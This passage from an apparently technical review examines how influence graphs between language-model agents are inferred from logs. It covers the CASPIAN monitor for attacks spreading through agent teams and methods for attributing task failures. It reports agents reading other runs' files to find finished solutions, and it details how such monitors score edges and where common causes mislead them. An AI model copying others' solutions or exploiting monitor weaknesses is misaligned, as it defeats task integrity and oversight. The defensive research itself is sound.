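Because single runs are short, the operator will usually need to combine several. The operator can build the regression rows separately within each run and then fit one regression to all the rows. Joining the runs end to end would treat the last steps of one run as the past of the next. With three lags, ten runs of 20 steps give 170 usable observations.

Differences between runs can act as a common cause. Suppose the planner and the coder are independent within each run, but some tasks make both busier throughout. If this shared difference has the same variance as each agent's random variation from step to step, adding the planner's last count to the coder's regression lowers the error variance from 1.50 to 1.33. With one lag and ten runs of 20 steps, F is typically about 23, so the false edge would easily pass the significance test. Giving each run its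 own intercept removes this effect.

Pooling also assumes that the agents influence one another in the same way in every run. If the planner makes the coder write more in half of the runs and less in the other half, the pooled coefficient may be close to zero. The operator should also match agents across runs by what they did, not by their number. Agent 3 does the same job every time in a processing chain, but in a team without fixed roles it may lead one run and follow in the next.

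Destefanis and Aste collected two batches of ten runs for many of their configurations, using identical prompts and the same model, to test how similar runs of the same system are. After correction for multiple tests, the number of messages differed significantly between batches in none of the 27 comparisons on the chain task and in 13 of 27 on the shared-specification task. In one configuration, the average was 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. An operator should therefore compare batches before pooling them and, when calculating p-values from mismatched runs, swap series only between runs in the same batch.

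Runs may not be independent. In 18 of Destefanis and Aste's runs, agents read files from a different run, and in 16 of those they found a finished solution. A planner in one run could then influence a coder in another, so the operator should remove such runs or prevent agents from reading other runs' files.

### Changes of behaviour within a run

Agents' behavior also changes during a run. Destefanis and Aste found that teams began with a round of introductions, followed by repeated messages between fewer pairs. In one batch of the shared-specification task, 90% of the pairs that ever exchanged messages had done so within about the first 20% of the messaging period.

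A change in the average message rate during a run can create edges between unrelated agents. Suppose two agents independently send an average of five messages per step for the first ten steps and one per step for the next 40. High counts from either agent are more likely during the busy opening, when the other agent is also busy, so each agent's counts help predict the other's. Adding one agent's last count to the model of the other lowers the error variance by about 11%, with a typical p-value of about 0.02. The operator can avoid this by testing the phases separately or by giving each phase its own intercept. Separate tests also allow the influence to differ between phases, but each test has less data.

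If the time of the change is unknown, the operator can look for it in the data. *Detecting Structural Shifts in Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Fréchet Statistics* (2023) does this for event times, using a matrix of the areas under the kernels to represent who influences whom. With only a few events per agent, however, the matrices would be too uncertain to compare between consecutive parts of a run.

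An operator with many runs of the same system, say 100, can also fit a separate regression for each step, using one observation from each run. The relation then no longer has to stay the same over time, but the runs must reach the same stage at the same step, which they may not. In teams of eight on the shared-specification task, 90% of pairs had made contact by about 20% of the way through the run in one batch and about 60% in the other. Aligning runs by a recorded event, such as the first write to the finished program, is safer than aligning them by step number.

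## Why AI agents can predict one another without interacting

The agents in a team often run on the same model, follow the same system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and work on the same task. Any of these can make one agent's past steps useful for predicting another's next step, even if neither reads what the other writes. The tests then produce false edges, like the one from tester to reviewer.

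### What agents share

A model or prompt can't create an edge by itself, because it stays the same throughout a run and the intercept in each regression absorbs anything constant. But it can make agents react alike to things that do change. Suppose two copies of a coding agent receive the same specification and never communicate. Both plan, write code, and then test it. If one starts a step earlier, its counts will help predict the other's.

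The table lists the main common causes in a team of AI agents. An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to the others.

| Common cause | Can the operator record it? | Can a test condition on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Usually, as a name and version | Not within one run, because it doesn't change; the operator has to compare runs with different models |
| Same system prompt | Yes for the operator's own team, rarely on a public platform | Not within one run, for the same reason |
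| Stage of the task | Partly, from events such as the first passing test | Yes, with a separate intercept for each stage |
| Orchestrator's broadcast | Yes, with its time | Yes, as another series with enough lags |
| Group feedback | Yes | Yes, as another series |
| Shared file | Yes, if the log includes each read and the contents at that time | Yes, though a count of reads ignores the contents |
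| Human operator | Only actions taken through logged tools | Only for those actions |

A broadcast goes to every agent at once, but a busy agent may open it three steps after an idle one. The idle agent's activity then helps predict the busy agent's, so the test must include at least three lags of the broadcast, or the time each agent opened it.

Conditioning can also hide real influence. If the planner decides when testing begins, it affects the coder partly through the stage of the task, and a separate intercept for each stage will remove that effect. Conditioning on a file that the planner writes and the coder reads does the same. An operator can safely condition on a stage, file or broadcast that comes from outside the team, but one that an agent produced belongs in the graph as a node on the path between agents.

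### Feedback to a whole group

Group feedback is a special case because the agents' own actions produce it. The guessing game that Riedl and Rosas describe comes from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). The ten agents proposed whole numbers from 0 to 50, exchanged no messages and did not know the size of the group. Their only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low.

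These agents can still affect one another through the feedback. Suppose the target is 210 and the proposals add up to 205. The agents learn that the total is too low, and most will probably go higher. If one agent had proposed ten more, the total would have been 215, and the other nine would probably have gone lower. A graph that includes the feedback as a node needs only 20 edges, ten into it and ten out. A graph of the agents alone may show up to 90 edges, but none is a direct influence, so there is no channel between two agents to block. Conditioning on the full history of the feedback should remove all of these edges, since an agent has no other information about the rest of the group.

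Riedl ran 600 groups using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three randomised prompt conditions. The *plain* prompt gave the rules and recommended a binary search, in which an agent guesses the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The *theory of mind* prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

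Agents that only follow the feedback can look coordinated, because they all go down after "too high" and up after "too low". Riedl used three main baselines to separate this shared rhythm from coordination:

- Shuffling the proposals among agents within each round, which removes any stable roles but keeps the round's total.
- Shuffling short blocks of rounds, which keeps the proposals within a block together but breaks longer patterns over time.
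- Simulating naive agents that follow a strict binary search. They all make the same guess, so they usually fail unless the target is divisible by the number of agents.

Riedl measured the synergy between pairs of agents and found that, compared with shuffled data, it was significant in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and 18% of the theory of mind groups. Riedl then recorded the proposals at three levels instead of two and removed what the naive agents would have done. Synergy remained only in the theory of mind condition (p = 0.025). Much of the apparent coordination in the other two conditions may therefore have come from agents following the same feedback independently.

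The p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence, since a Bonferroni correction for three conditions would require 0.017. The result also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With the same three levels but a simpler correction for time trends, the pattern reversed, and only the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy.

Riedl got a clearer result by calculating how much information three agents' proposals gave about the group's next error, the gap between its total and the target. The amount was about zero in the plain and persona conditions but clearly positive with the theory of mind prompt (p ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). In that condition, three agents' proposals gave no more information than those of the most informative two. Riedl concludes that the agents responded to the shared signal rather than to particular peers.

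Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompt must have caused the change in how well the agents' behaviour predicted the group's. No agent gained a way to contact another. An operator who saw new edges after a similar change of prompt could wrongly conclude that the agents had started to communicate.

### Anticipation can reverse an edge

Agents given the theory of mind prompt were told to anticipate one another, and some did. One reasoned that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely."

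If one agent forecasts another's move and acts first, a Granger test can get the direction of influence backwards. Suppose the planner adds upcoming work to a backlog file and sends the matching instructions two steps later. The coder reads the file and starts work after one step. The planner influences the coder through the file, but the coder's output rises before the planner's instruction count does.

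If the log omits the backlog, the backlog is a delayed common cause like the one described earlier. With the same weights and noise, the coder's past lowers the error variance in predicting the planner by 25%, but the planner's past does not help predict the coder. The test therefore finds one edge, from coder to planner. Yet stopping the coder would not change the planner's instructions, while changing the backlog would change the coder's work.

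A coder that forecasts only from the planner's recorded past should not cause this error, because the test already includes that past, but the error can still occur if the test has too few lags. Suppose the planner alternates between two projects, so its count at each step is 0.8 times its count two steps earlier plus noise. The coder knows this pattern, and its output at each step equals the planner's expected count at the next step. Including the coder's past then lowers the error variance in predicting the planner's count by 64% in a one-lag test, but does not lower it in a two-lag test.

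A coarse record can have the same effect. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) describes a leader whose next value is always 4x(1 − x), where x is its current value. This rule is chaotic but deterministic, so a follower can respond to the leader's next value in advance. In the extreme case, the follower's value always equals that next value.

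Suppose the log records only whether each value is above one half. The leader's record then looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so its past doesn't help predict its next value, but the follower's last value predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy is therefore one bit from follower to leader and zero from leader to follower, the reverse of the actual influence. If the log held exact values, each series would be perfectly predictable from its own past, and the test would find no edge. Message counts and stance scores are also coarse records of what agents do, so an operator should be wary of an edge from one agent to another when the first can forecast the second.

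### Evidence from Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, many of these causes operate at once, and the public data omit most of them. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54.8% of posts in the site's first 12 days appeared during the six busiest hours of the day, compared with the 25% expected if posts were spread evenly. An analyst can condition on the time of day, but not on instructions that humans gave in private. Price and colleagues warn that public records alone aren't enough to determine how much of the activity humans prompted.

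In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish human-driven from autonomous posts by their timing. Agents on the platform typically wake on a fixed schedule, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the intervals irregular. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give more than 1.

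Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), with the other 29.9% in between. To check these labels, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to actively involved humans returning first.

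There are reasons to doubt the labels, however. Li also reports that 47.9% of authors active in the first few days after the restart had regular timing, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before humans did. The two explanations conflict. Neither promotional content nor the owners' profiles matched the timing labels. An agent can also have irregular timing without human involvement. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at random on one wake in four scores 0.87, which puts it in the middle group.

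Some of Li's evidence of common causes doesn't depend on the labels. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. A test on their activity could easily find strong edges between them, but Li attributes the pattern to one operator running a script. The phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown. Li traced it to an instruction file that the platform gave to agents, so agents that use the phrase one after another may have read the same file.

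Two other studies looked for signs that agents adapt to one another. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. Similarity to random posts from the same day, a baseline that allows for topics many agents take up at once, changed by about the same amount. Agents' writing also didn't shift toward their own highest-rated posts any more than it appeared to when the researchers shuffled the ratings.

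This is good evidence against a lasting effect on what the agents post. A brief effect could still disappear in an average over 20 posts, and the comparison excludes comments, where an immediate response would appear.

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 Moltbook communities over 18 weeks. Posts within many specialised communities became more alike, while the platform as a whole became more varied. But in the communities that converged, agents active for at least ten weeks did not become significantly more alike, as they might have if they were influencing their neighbours. Newcomers already resembled the community they chose. On a scale where 1 means identical, their first posts scored 0.47 for similarity to that community and 0.34 for similarity to a random other one. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared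 with 3.4.

These results favour sorting over gradual adaptation, but they don't rule out immediate adaptation. A language model can imitate text as soon as it has read it, so a newcomer that read the community's posts before writing may show their influence from its first post. The data also omit the system prompts, which may determine both where an agent posts and how it writes. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) treats reply links on Moltbook as evidence of association only, and calls for controlled simulations that vary prompts, models and memory.

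### Similarity and influence

Sociologists have long faced the same problem with people. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because they both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would help stop Ian from jumping only if Joey influences Ian.

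Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form links. Shalizi and Thomas show that if the similarity involves a hidden trait that also affects behaviour, observation alone cannot generally separate it from influence. For two linked agents, A and B, the argument has three steps:

1. B's past behaviour gives an imperfect indication of B's hidden trait.
2. A and B tend to have similar traits, so A's past behaviour gives a further indication of B's trait.
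3. B's trait affects what B does next, so A's past helps predict B even when the prediction already includes B's own past.

Suppose the trait and the noise at each step each have a variance of 1, and the traits of linked agents have a correlation of 0.8. Across many such pairs, predicting B from its own last value leaves an error variance of 1.50, and adding A's last value lowers it to 1.40. With 200 pairs, F is typically about 14, so the false edge easily passes the test. Using the last ten values of both agents shrinks the improvement to less than 1%, because B's own past then reveals most of its trait. A separate intercept for each agent would also remove a constant trait. But neither remedy is reliable if the trait changes over time or affects how behaviour changes, for example if two agents with similar prompts both speed up near a deadline.

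Limiting the tests to pairs that can communicate doesn't solve the problem either, because those pairs may be the most alike. Comparing the two directions of a link is no more reliable. Some researchers had argued that it is evidence of influence when a person's behaviour follows that of a friend they named more than the friend's behaviour follows theirs. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who each named one friend. A hidden trait affected both friendships and behaviour, but nobody influenced anyone else. The difference between the two directions still had the sign expected of influence in about 77% of 5,000 simulations.

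A researcher can separate the two explanations by recording either the part of the trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects who is linked to whom. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (2016) takes a related approach, inferring hidden positions in the network.

An operator of AI agents can separate influence from homophily much more easily than a sociologist can, because the operator knows the models and prompts and often decides which agents can exchange messages. If those decisions depend only on recorded facts, homophily is not a serious obstacle, though an unlogged human instruction or shared file can still mislead the test. An analyst with only public Moltbook data doesn't have the prompts and doesn't control which agents can exchange messages.

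### Pairing agents across runs

Shalizi and Thomas mention a useful comparison from Elwert and Christakis's study of widowhood. It requires a third person who is as similar to the subject as the linked person is, but who cannot have influenced the subject. Any dependence on that third person must come from similarity, so a stronger dependence on the linked person suggests influence.

Repeated runs provide such a comparison for AI agents, because the operator can reuse the mismatched pairs from the permutation tests, with the planner from one run and the coder from another. If the runs can't exchange information, an edge in these pairs points to the prompt or to stages that every run goes through, rather than to influence between the two agents. Unless the operator first aligns the runs by stage, the comparison may miss this shared pattern.

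In recordings of the brain and heart, Alexandre and Finc replaced one person's brain signals with another's. In sleep, 4% of the possible brain–heart edges passed the test in these mismatched recordings, compared with 34% in the real ones. In one set of awake recordings, where the controls also included shifting the body signals in time, 12% passed in the controls and 28% in the real recordings. The control rate was therefore about an eighth of the real rate in sleep, but more than two fifths of it in the awake recordings.

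The pairing doesn't detect causes specific to one run. Suppose the source in the delayed common cause example has two parts with equal variance: stages that are the same in every run, and bug reports that differ between runs. Agent 2's past still lowers the error variance for agent 3 by 25% within a run, but by only 6% across runs. An operator who attributed the difference to influence would be wrong, because neither agent influences the other.

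Alexandre and Finc's data show the same limitation. Breathing affects both the brain and the heart, but one person's breathing doesn't follow another's, so pairing recordings from different people can't reveal its effect. When the researchers left breathing out of the sleep analysis, 38 new edges appeared. Five appeared when they instead left out a time-shifted copy of breathing, which served as a placebo.

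Comparing series across runs can also make a real influence look false. If the planner follows the same script in every run and the coder always obeys, the planner's series from one run will predict the coder's series from another. An edge that appears across runs is therefore a reason to doubt that one agent influences the other, but it doesn't rule that influence out.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

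For causes specific to one run, the operator can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the edge. Alexandre and Finc calculate a *robustness value* for each edge in three steps. For an edge from planner to coder, the steps would be:

1. Subtract the planner's estimated contribution from the coder's series, which removes the edge.
2. Add a simulated hidden cause to both series, so that it reaches the planner first and the coder later.
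3. Find the weakest hidden cause that brings the edge back to its original size.

They measure the strength of the hidden cause as the larger of its shares of the two series' variance. They repeat the search for 20 kinds of hidden cause and report the lowest result. A low value means a weak hidden cause would be enough to explain the edge.

If neither the series nor the hidden cause has any memory, a hidden cause that accounts for a share s of the variance in each series lowers the error variance by a fraction s². It would need a share of 50% to produce an edge that lowers the error variance by 25%, and about 26% to match the 6.7% reduction from the planner-to-coder edge in the earlier worked example.

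The share of edges that a hidden cause could explain is easier to interpret when the operator compares the hidden cause with one they have measured. Alexandre and Finc make this comparison by dividing the robustness value by the strength of breathing. In sleep, a hidden cause no stronger than breathing could explain 49% of the brain–heart edges that appeared both with and without breathing in the analysis. In the two sets of awake recordings, it could explain 94% and 79%. An operator could use the bug reports in the same way as breathing.

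The researchers also tested the method on simulated recordings with 265 true edges and 36 false edges created by hidden causes. Ranking edges by robustness value placed a true edge above a false one 80% of the time. Ranking them by size did so only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the hidden cause was strong, every false edge it produced was larger than every true edge, so an operator can't assume an edge is true because it is large.

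The robustness value has no margin of error, and a weaker hidden cause of a kind outside the 20 might produce the same edge. In one simulation, a hidden cause that changed the size of the signals' fluctuations produced a false edge that looked as robust as the true ones. The 20 kinds are slow noise and fading oscillations, which represent breathing better than a broadcast or a sudden change of task. An operator would need to simulate causes that resemble those in an agent team.

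A high value is also less reassuring for AI agents than for a brain and a heart, because two copies of one model that read the same unlogged file may produce almost the same output. A hidden cause could therefore account for nearly all the variation in both series, so an important edge still needs an experiment, such as randomly withholding the planner's messages.

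## Predictive graphs built from agent logs

Researchers have started to build graphs from the logs of language-model agents, usually to detect an attack or to find out why a task failed. Few come from anything like a Granger test. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 methods for finding the agent or step responsible for a failure, and classes one as causal discovery and none as a Granger test. The comparison covers only failure attribution, so plain pairwise Granger tests may have been used on agent logs for other purposes.

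Learned versions of the Granger graph appeared earlier in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Amortized causal discovery trains one neural network on many systems that share dynamics but have different graphs. The network outputs a graph for each system and is trained to make that graph improve predictions of the next values. In 2023, Pina, De Silva and Artaud used the method in cooperative games to look for links between each agent's observations and the team's reward, so they could penalise "lazy" agents. These links don't show which agents influence one another.

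The later work that Qi and colleagues review relies more on changes to agents' actions, real or hypothetical. One method randomises or masks an agent's actions to measure that agent's effect on the team's reward. Another splits an action's effect into the part that passes through other agents' responses and the part through the environment.

Five recent systems build graphs from the logs of language-model agents. None of their developers measured the precision and recall of edges between agents against a known influence graph. Most of the evidence is performance on later tasks, such as detecting an attack or naming the step that caused a failure.

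### How CASPIAN scores influence

The system closest to a Granger test is a monitor that Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) describe in *CASPIAN*. It looks for attacks that start with one agent and spread to others. After each turn, it does the following:

1. Convert the log into events, each with a source agent, a target agent and one of four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and execution data such as response time and errors. A broadcast becomes a separate event for every agent that can see it.
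2. Discard events between agents that have no possible link, using an exposure graph.
3. For each source, target and channel, average the turn's events into two short lists of numbers, u for the source's side and v for the target's side. Text enters as embeddings.
4. Estimate how much information u gives about v beyond the target's own history in that channel, h. The history is a running average that excludes the current turn.
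5. Combine the four channels into one matrix, with a score for every possible edge.

The score in step 4 is the conditional mutual information I(u; v | h). CASPIAN estimates it by replacing the values with ranks and then treating the data as Gaussian. If u and v are single numbers, the score is −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between them after allowing for h. For r = 0.5, the score is 0.14 nats.

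Venkatesh and colleagues call these scores causal influence, but they define influence as predictive dependence. By their definition, a source influences a target if its activity gives information about the target's behaviour that the target's own history does not. CASPIAN therefore produces a weighted predictive graph, restricted to pairs that could have affected each other.

A Granger test uses the source's past, while CASPIAN's score compares the source and the target in the same turn. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the direction of an edge comes mainly from the log's record of who sent what to whom.

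### Other agents as common causes

CASPIAN conditions on the target's history but not on what other agents did. Suppose an orchestrator sends a new instruction every turn, and the coder and tester both respond in that turn. Each response equals the instruction plus independent noise. The instruction and both noise terms have a variance of one and are independent from turn to turn, so the two responses have a correlation of 0.5. If the coder and tester also exchange messages, CASPIAN can give each direction between them a score of 0.14 nats, even if both ignore those messages.

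An ordinary Granger test would find no edge here, as in the earlier example of a source without memory that reaches both agents at once. Because CASPIAN uses same-turn data, it is vulnerable to a common cause that does not affect the ordinary test. Conditioning on the orchestrator's instruction would lower both scores to zero.

Venkatesh and colleagues argue that conditioning on the target agent's history reduces false findings of influence caused by shared prompts and tasks. This is reasonable when the shared cause changes slowly, because the target's history then contains much of the same information. Conditioning doesn't help when agents receive a new instruction, because no agent's history reflects it yet.

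The way CASPIAN builds u and v may add another error. Both represent the same events, so if a message's text enters both, they will be related even when the recipient ignores the message.

CASPIAN also keeps every score without testing whether it is larger than chance would produce. If u and v had four components each and the log had 50 turns, a simple estimate for two unrelated agents would average about 0.16 nats, which is more than the score of the false edge from the orchestrator's instruction. CASPIAN adjusts its estimates, which should reduce this error, but an operator would still need scores from unrelated runs to know which edges to believe.

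### From scores to an alarm

CASPIAN checks whether an attack is spreading by computing the two largest singular values of the whole matrix, which measure the strength of its two main patterns of influence. It starts a warning when the sum of the two values, the larger value, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger all rise in the same turn. The ratio condition is meant to separate an attack from an ordinary burst of activity.

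For example, suppose the two values go from 2.0 and 0.5 to 2.2 and 1.1. Their sum rises from 2.5 to 3.3 and their ratio from 0.25 to 0.50, so a warning starts. CASPIAN raises an alarm at once if two further conditions hold:

- The ratio has jumped, or the influence is spread over several channels.
- Some path through the team has no weak edge, meaning that its weakest edge is at least as strong as a weighted average of all the edges.

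Otherwise, CASPIAN checks whether the warning lasts for a set period. That period is one divided by the gap between the ratio and 1, or two turns in this example.

The published formulas make the first of these conditions redundant. They define a jump as a relative change in the ratio that exceeds its absolute change. Because the ratio starts below 1, its relative rise is always larger than its absolute rise (100% against 0.25 in the example), so every warning counts as a jump. The spread over channels should therefore never affect the alarm. Yet when Venkatesh and colleagues raised the threshold for that spread from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of attacks detected within five turns fell from 75.2% to 71.0%. The software that produced these results probably differs from the published formulas.

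### How well CASPIAN detects attacks

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run in four agent frameworks. In one of them, AutoGen, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of attacks at a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of harmless runs. The best competing method, a language model that read each complete log after the run, detected 71.3%. BlindGuard, a graph-based detector, was the best competitor that can raise an alarm during a run, and it detected 64.5%. CASPIAN detected 79.2% of attacks within five turns, compared with 52.1% for BlindGuard.

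The detection rates for a second framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. The rate is 84.2% in the comparison with other methods, but 71.8% to 76.1% for individual attack types, which cannot average to 84.2%. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than BlindGuard's 61.2% and the 68.6% from reading complete logs.

The researchers also replaced or removed parts of CASPIAN. AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen attack run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless run.

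| Version | AUROC | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | Attacks detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between source and target | 0.748 | 53.4% | 57.5% |
| Mutual information, ignoring history | 0.797 | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Conditional transfer entropy on full agent states | 0.908 | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| CASPIAN, messages only | 0.806 | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| CASPIAN, without execution data | 0.883 | 75.3% | 71.2% |
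| Full CASPIAN | 0.906 | 79.0% | 74.3% |

Conditioning on the target's history seems to help a lot, which is consistent with the logic of the Granger test. The compact vectors perform about as well as full agent states on AUROC and better on the other two measures. Much of the signal is absent from messages alone, so an operator who logs only the conversation will probably get weaker results.

None of these versions conditions on other agents, so the table can't show how many of the scores come from common causes. This limitation matters less for an alarm that detects changes in the whole network than for a map of influence.

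### How well CASPIAN finds the agents responsible

CASPIAN also identifies three agents when it raises an alarm. The *origin* has the most outgoing influence at the first warning. The *amplifier* has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, and the *bridge* has the highest product of the two. Across two benchmarks and three frameworks, CASPIAN identified the origin in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, the amplifier in 69% to 81%, and the bridge in 65% to 73%.

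The reported rate for getting all three roles right ranges from 32.6% to 50.9%. In all six settings, it equals the product of the three separate rates to within 0.1 percentage points. For example, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 = 0.509. Errors in the three roles would have to be almost perfectly independent in every setting for the rates to match this closely, so the researchers may have multiplied the rates instead of counting the runs that got all three roles right.

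The result for the origin is the most convincing of these because the researchers knew which agent had received the malicious instruction or data. They worked out the other two roles from the logs. The amplifier, for example, is the agent whose output was reused by the most other agents after the attack began. They also reconstructed each attack's paths from message references, memory reads and writes, and tool outputs. On average, CASPIAN's three strongest paths had an overlap of 0.63 to 0.73 with the reconstructed paths, where 1 means identical.

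These paths show where the attack's content went, which is closer to exposure than to influence. A simpler method that followed the recorded messages and files, without transfer entropy, might recover the paths equally well. Venkatesh and colleagues compare CASPIAN's detection rates with those of other methods but do not do the same for the roles and paths.

### Causal discovery for failed tasks

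In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply causal discovery to a different problem, using the log of a failed task to identify the agent most responsible and the step with the decisive error. Theirs is the only method that Qi and colleagues classify as causal discovery.

To find the step that caused a failure, the method describes each step by its technical difficulty, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its text. Agents' behaviour changes during a run, so a neural network summarises the task, the agents' settings and the changing conditions in a *context vector*. Conditional-independence tests that include this vector determine which steps to connect in the graph. The method then uses regression coefficients along the graph's paths to rank the steps by their estimated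 effect on the failure. It adjusts this ranking by simulating what would have happened if each step had gone well.

The context vector works much like giving each phase of a run its own intercept, but the network learns what to adjust for. Ma and colleagues state that the method recovers the true graph as the data grow if, among other conditions, the context is sufficient, which in practice means that the vector has to account for the common causes. It can't account for an unlogged human instruction that leaves no trace in the task description, settings or log.

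To find the agent that caused a failure, the method starts from a graph of data flow, with an edge from one step to another if the second uses the first's output. It then reverses every edge, which Ma and colleagues call "performance causal inversion". They say that the reversed edges point from cause to effect, but their example contradicts this. If a data-collection agent passes bad data to an analysis agent, the first agent's error causes the second's failure, so the original edge already points from cause to effect. Reversing the edges is useful for tracing a failure back to its source, but the reversed edges don't show the direction of influence.

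### Scores on Who&When

The main test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed tasks in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. One part has logs of 5 to 10 steps from automatically generated teams, and the other has logs of up to 130 steps from hand-designed teams. Ma and colleagues' method identified the right step in 36.2% of the short logs and 18.2% of the long ones. The best of their comparison methods, in which the language model GPT-4o checked one step at a time, identified it in 25.5% of the short logs and 7.0% of the long ones.

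The results for agents were less clear. The method identified the right agent in 48.5% of the short logs, while GPT-4o did so in 54.3% when it read each whole log. On the long logs, the method scored 56.8% and GPT-4o scored 55.2%. Ma and colleagues split the 184 cases into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. That would leave about 18 test cases, so one case would change the overall accuracy by more than five percentage points.

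Removing the context vector lowered step accuracy on the short logs from 36.2% to 22.3%, the largest drop from removing any single part. This suggests that adjusting for changing conditions helps, but higher step accuracy doesn't prove that the edges are right.

Later methods have scored higher. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) compare several of them in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In A2P, a language model proposes a cause, suggests a correction and predicts the outcome. CHIEF turns the log into a hierarchy of causal graphs. The table shows how often each method identified the right step, with Ma and colleagues' own results added.

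| Method | Language model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Ma and colleagues' causal discovery | GPT-4o | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| A2P | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Reading the whole log | Opus 5 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues' influence graph | Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Better language models explain some of the progress. Opus 5 does better by reading the whole log than GPT-4o did with causal discovery. But A2P also beats causal discovery by 11 percentage points on both kinds of log when both use GPT-4o. For a single short log, structured reasoning about the text currently seems more useful than statistical tests on features of the steps.

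Ma and colleagues also used their diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs. The success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after random changes. This shows that the diagnoses contained useful information, but not that the causal graph was necessary, because the experiment didn't include repairs based on an ordinary language model's diagnosis.

### Influence graphs that a language model draws

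Bakish and colleagues have a language model read the log of a failed task, group the steps into nodes and draw an edge when a later node reused earlier work in a way that contributed to the failure. They use no time series or statistical test. Each edge has a note on what the later node inherited and what went wrong as a result. Another stage checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds. A separate agent then starts from a suspicious node and follows the edges backwards, checking the original text before it names a step.

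This approach has a clear advantage for short logs, because the model can draw an edge from a single message, whereas a log of eight steps is too short for a Granger test. If two agents quoted the same instruction, the model may also identify it as a common cause, where a pairwise test would wrongly indicate that one agent influenced the other.

However, the edges have no p-values or known error rate. If the coder's patch resembles the planner's instruction, the model may draw an edge even though the coder would have written the same patch without the instruction. The graph is also designed to include only reuse that the model links to the failure, so a missing edge isn't evidence that one agent had no influence on another.

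The researchers tested how much the graph helps by giving Opus 5 the same 125 short logs in different forms:

| Form of the log | Right step | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% | 58 |
| Consecutive steps by the same agent grouped together | 48.8% | 61 |
| Groups with summaries and influence edges | 52.0% | 65 |
| Graph with flexible groups, read all at once | 50.4% | 63 |
| Graph with flexible groups, explored by an agent | 55.2% | 69 |

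Adding summaries and edges to the grouped log gained four cases, though the summaries may account for some of them. The best version gained 11 cases over the raw log, partly because the agent could choose what to inspect. These gains are small, but the graph also helped the three other language models the researchers tried. Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that they could not score the edges directly because they had no reference graph.

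### Graphs of errors instead of agents

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) combine order in time with prediction, as a Granger test does, but their nodes are types of error rather than agents. An edge from formatting errors to lost context, for example, would mean that the first tends to lead to the second. They argue that models based on event rates, such as Hawkes processes, suit agent errors poorly because the errors are sparse and only partly ordered. Their method instead treats each run as one observation.

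An edge from error A to error B has to pass three thresholds:

- At least three runs contain both errors.
- A comes first in at least 55% of the runs where both occur and their order is clear.
- B is at least five percentage points more common in runs with A than in runs without it.

These thresholds are lenient. With exactly three ordered runs, one error must come first in at least two, so one direction always passes the second threshold. The third threshold doesn't rule out common causes. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and errors A and B each occur in 60% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, independently within each group. B then occurs in 50% of runs with A and 33% of runs without it. This 17-point difference easily passes the threshold, although neither error leads to the other.

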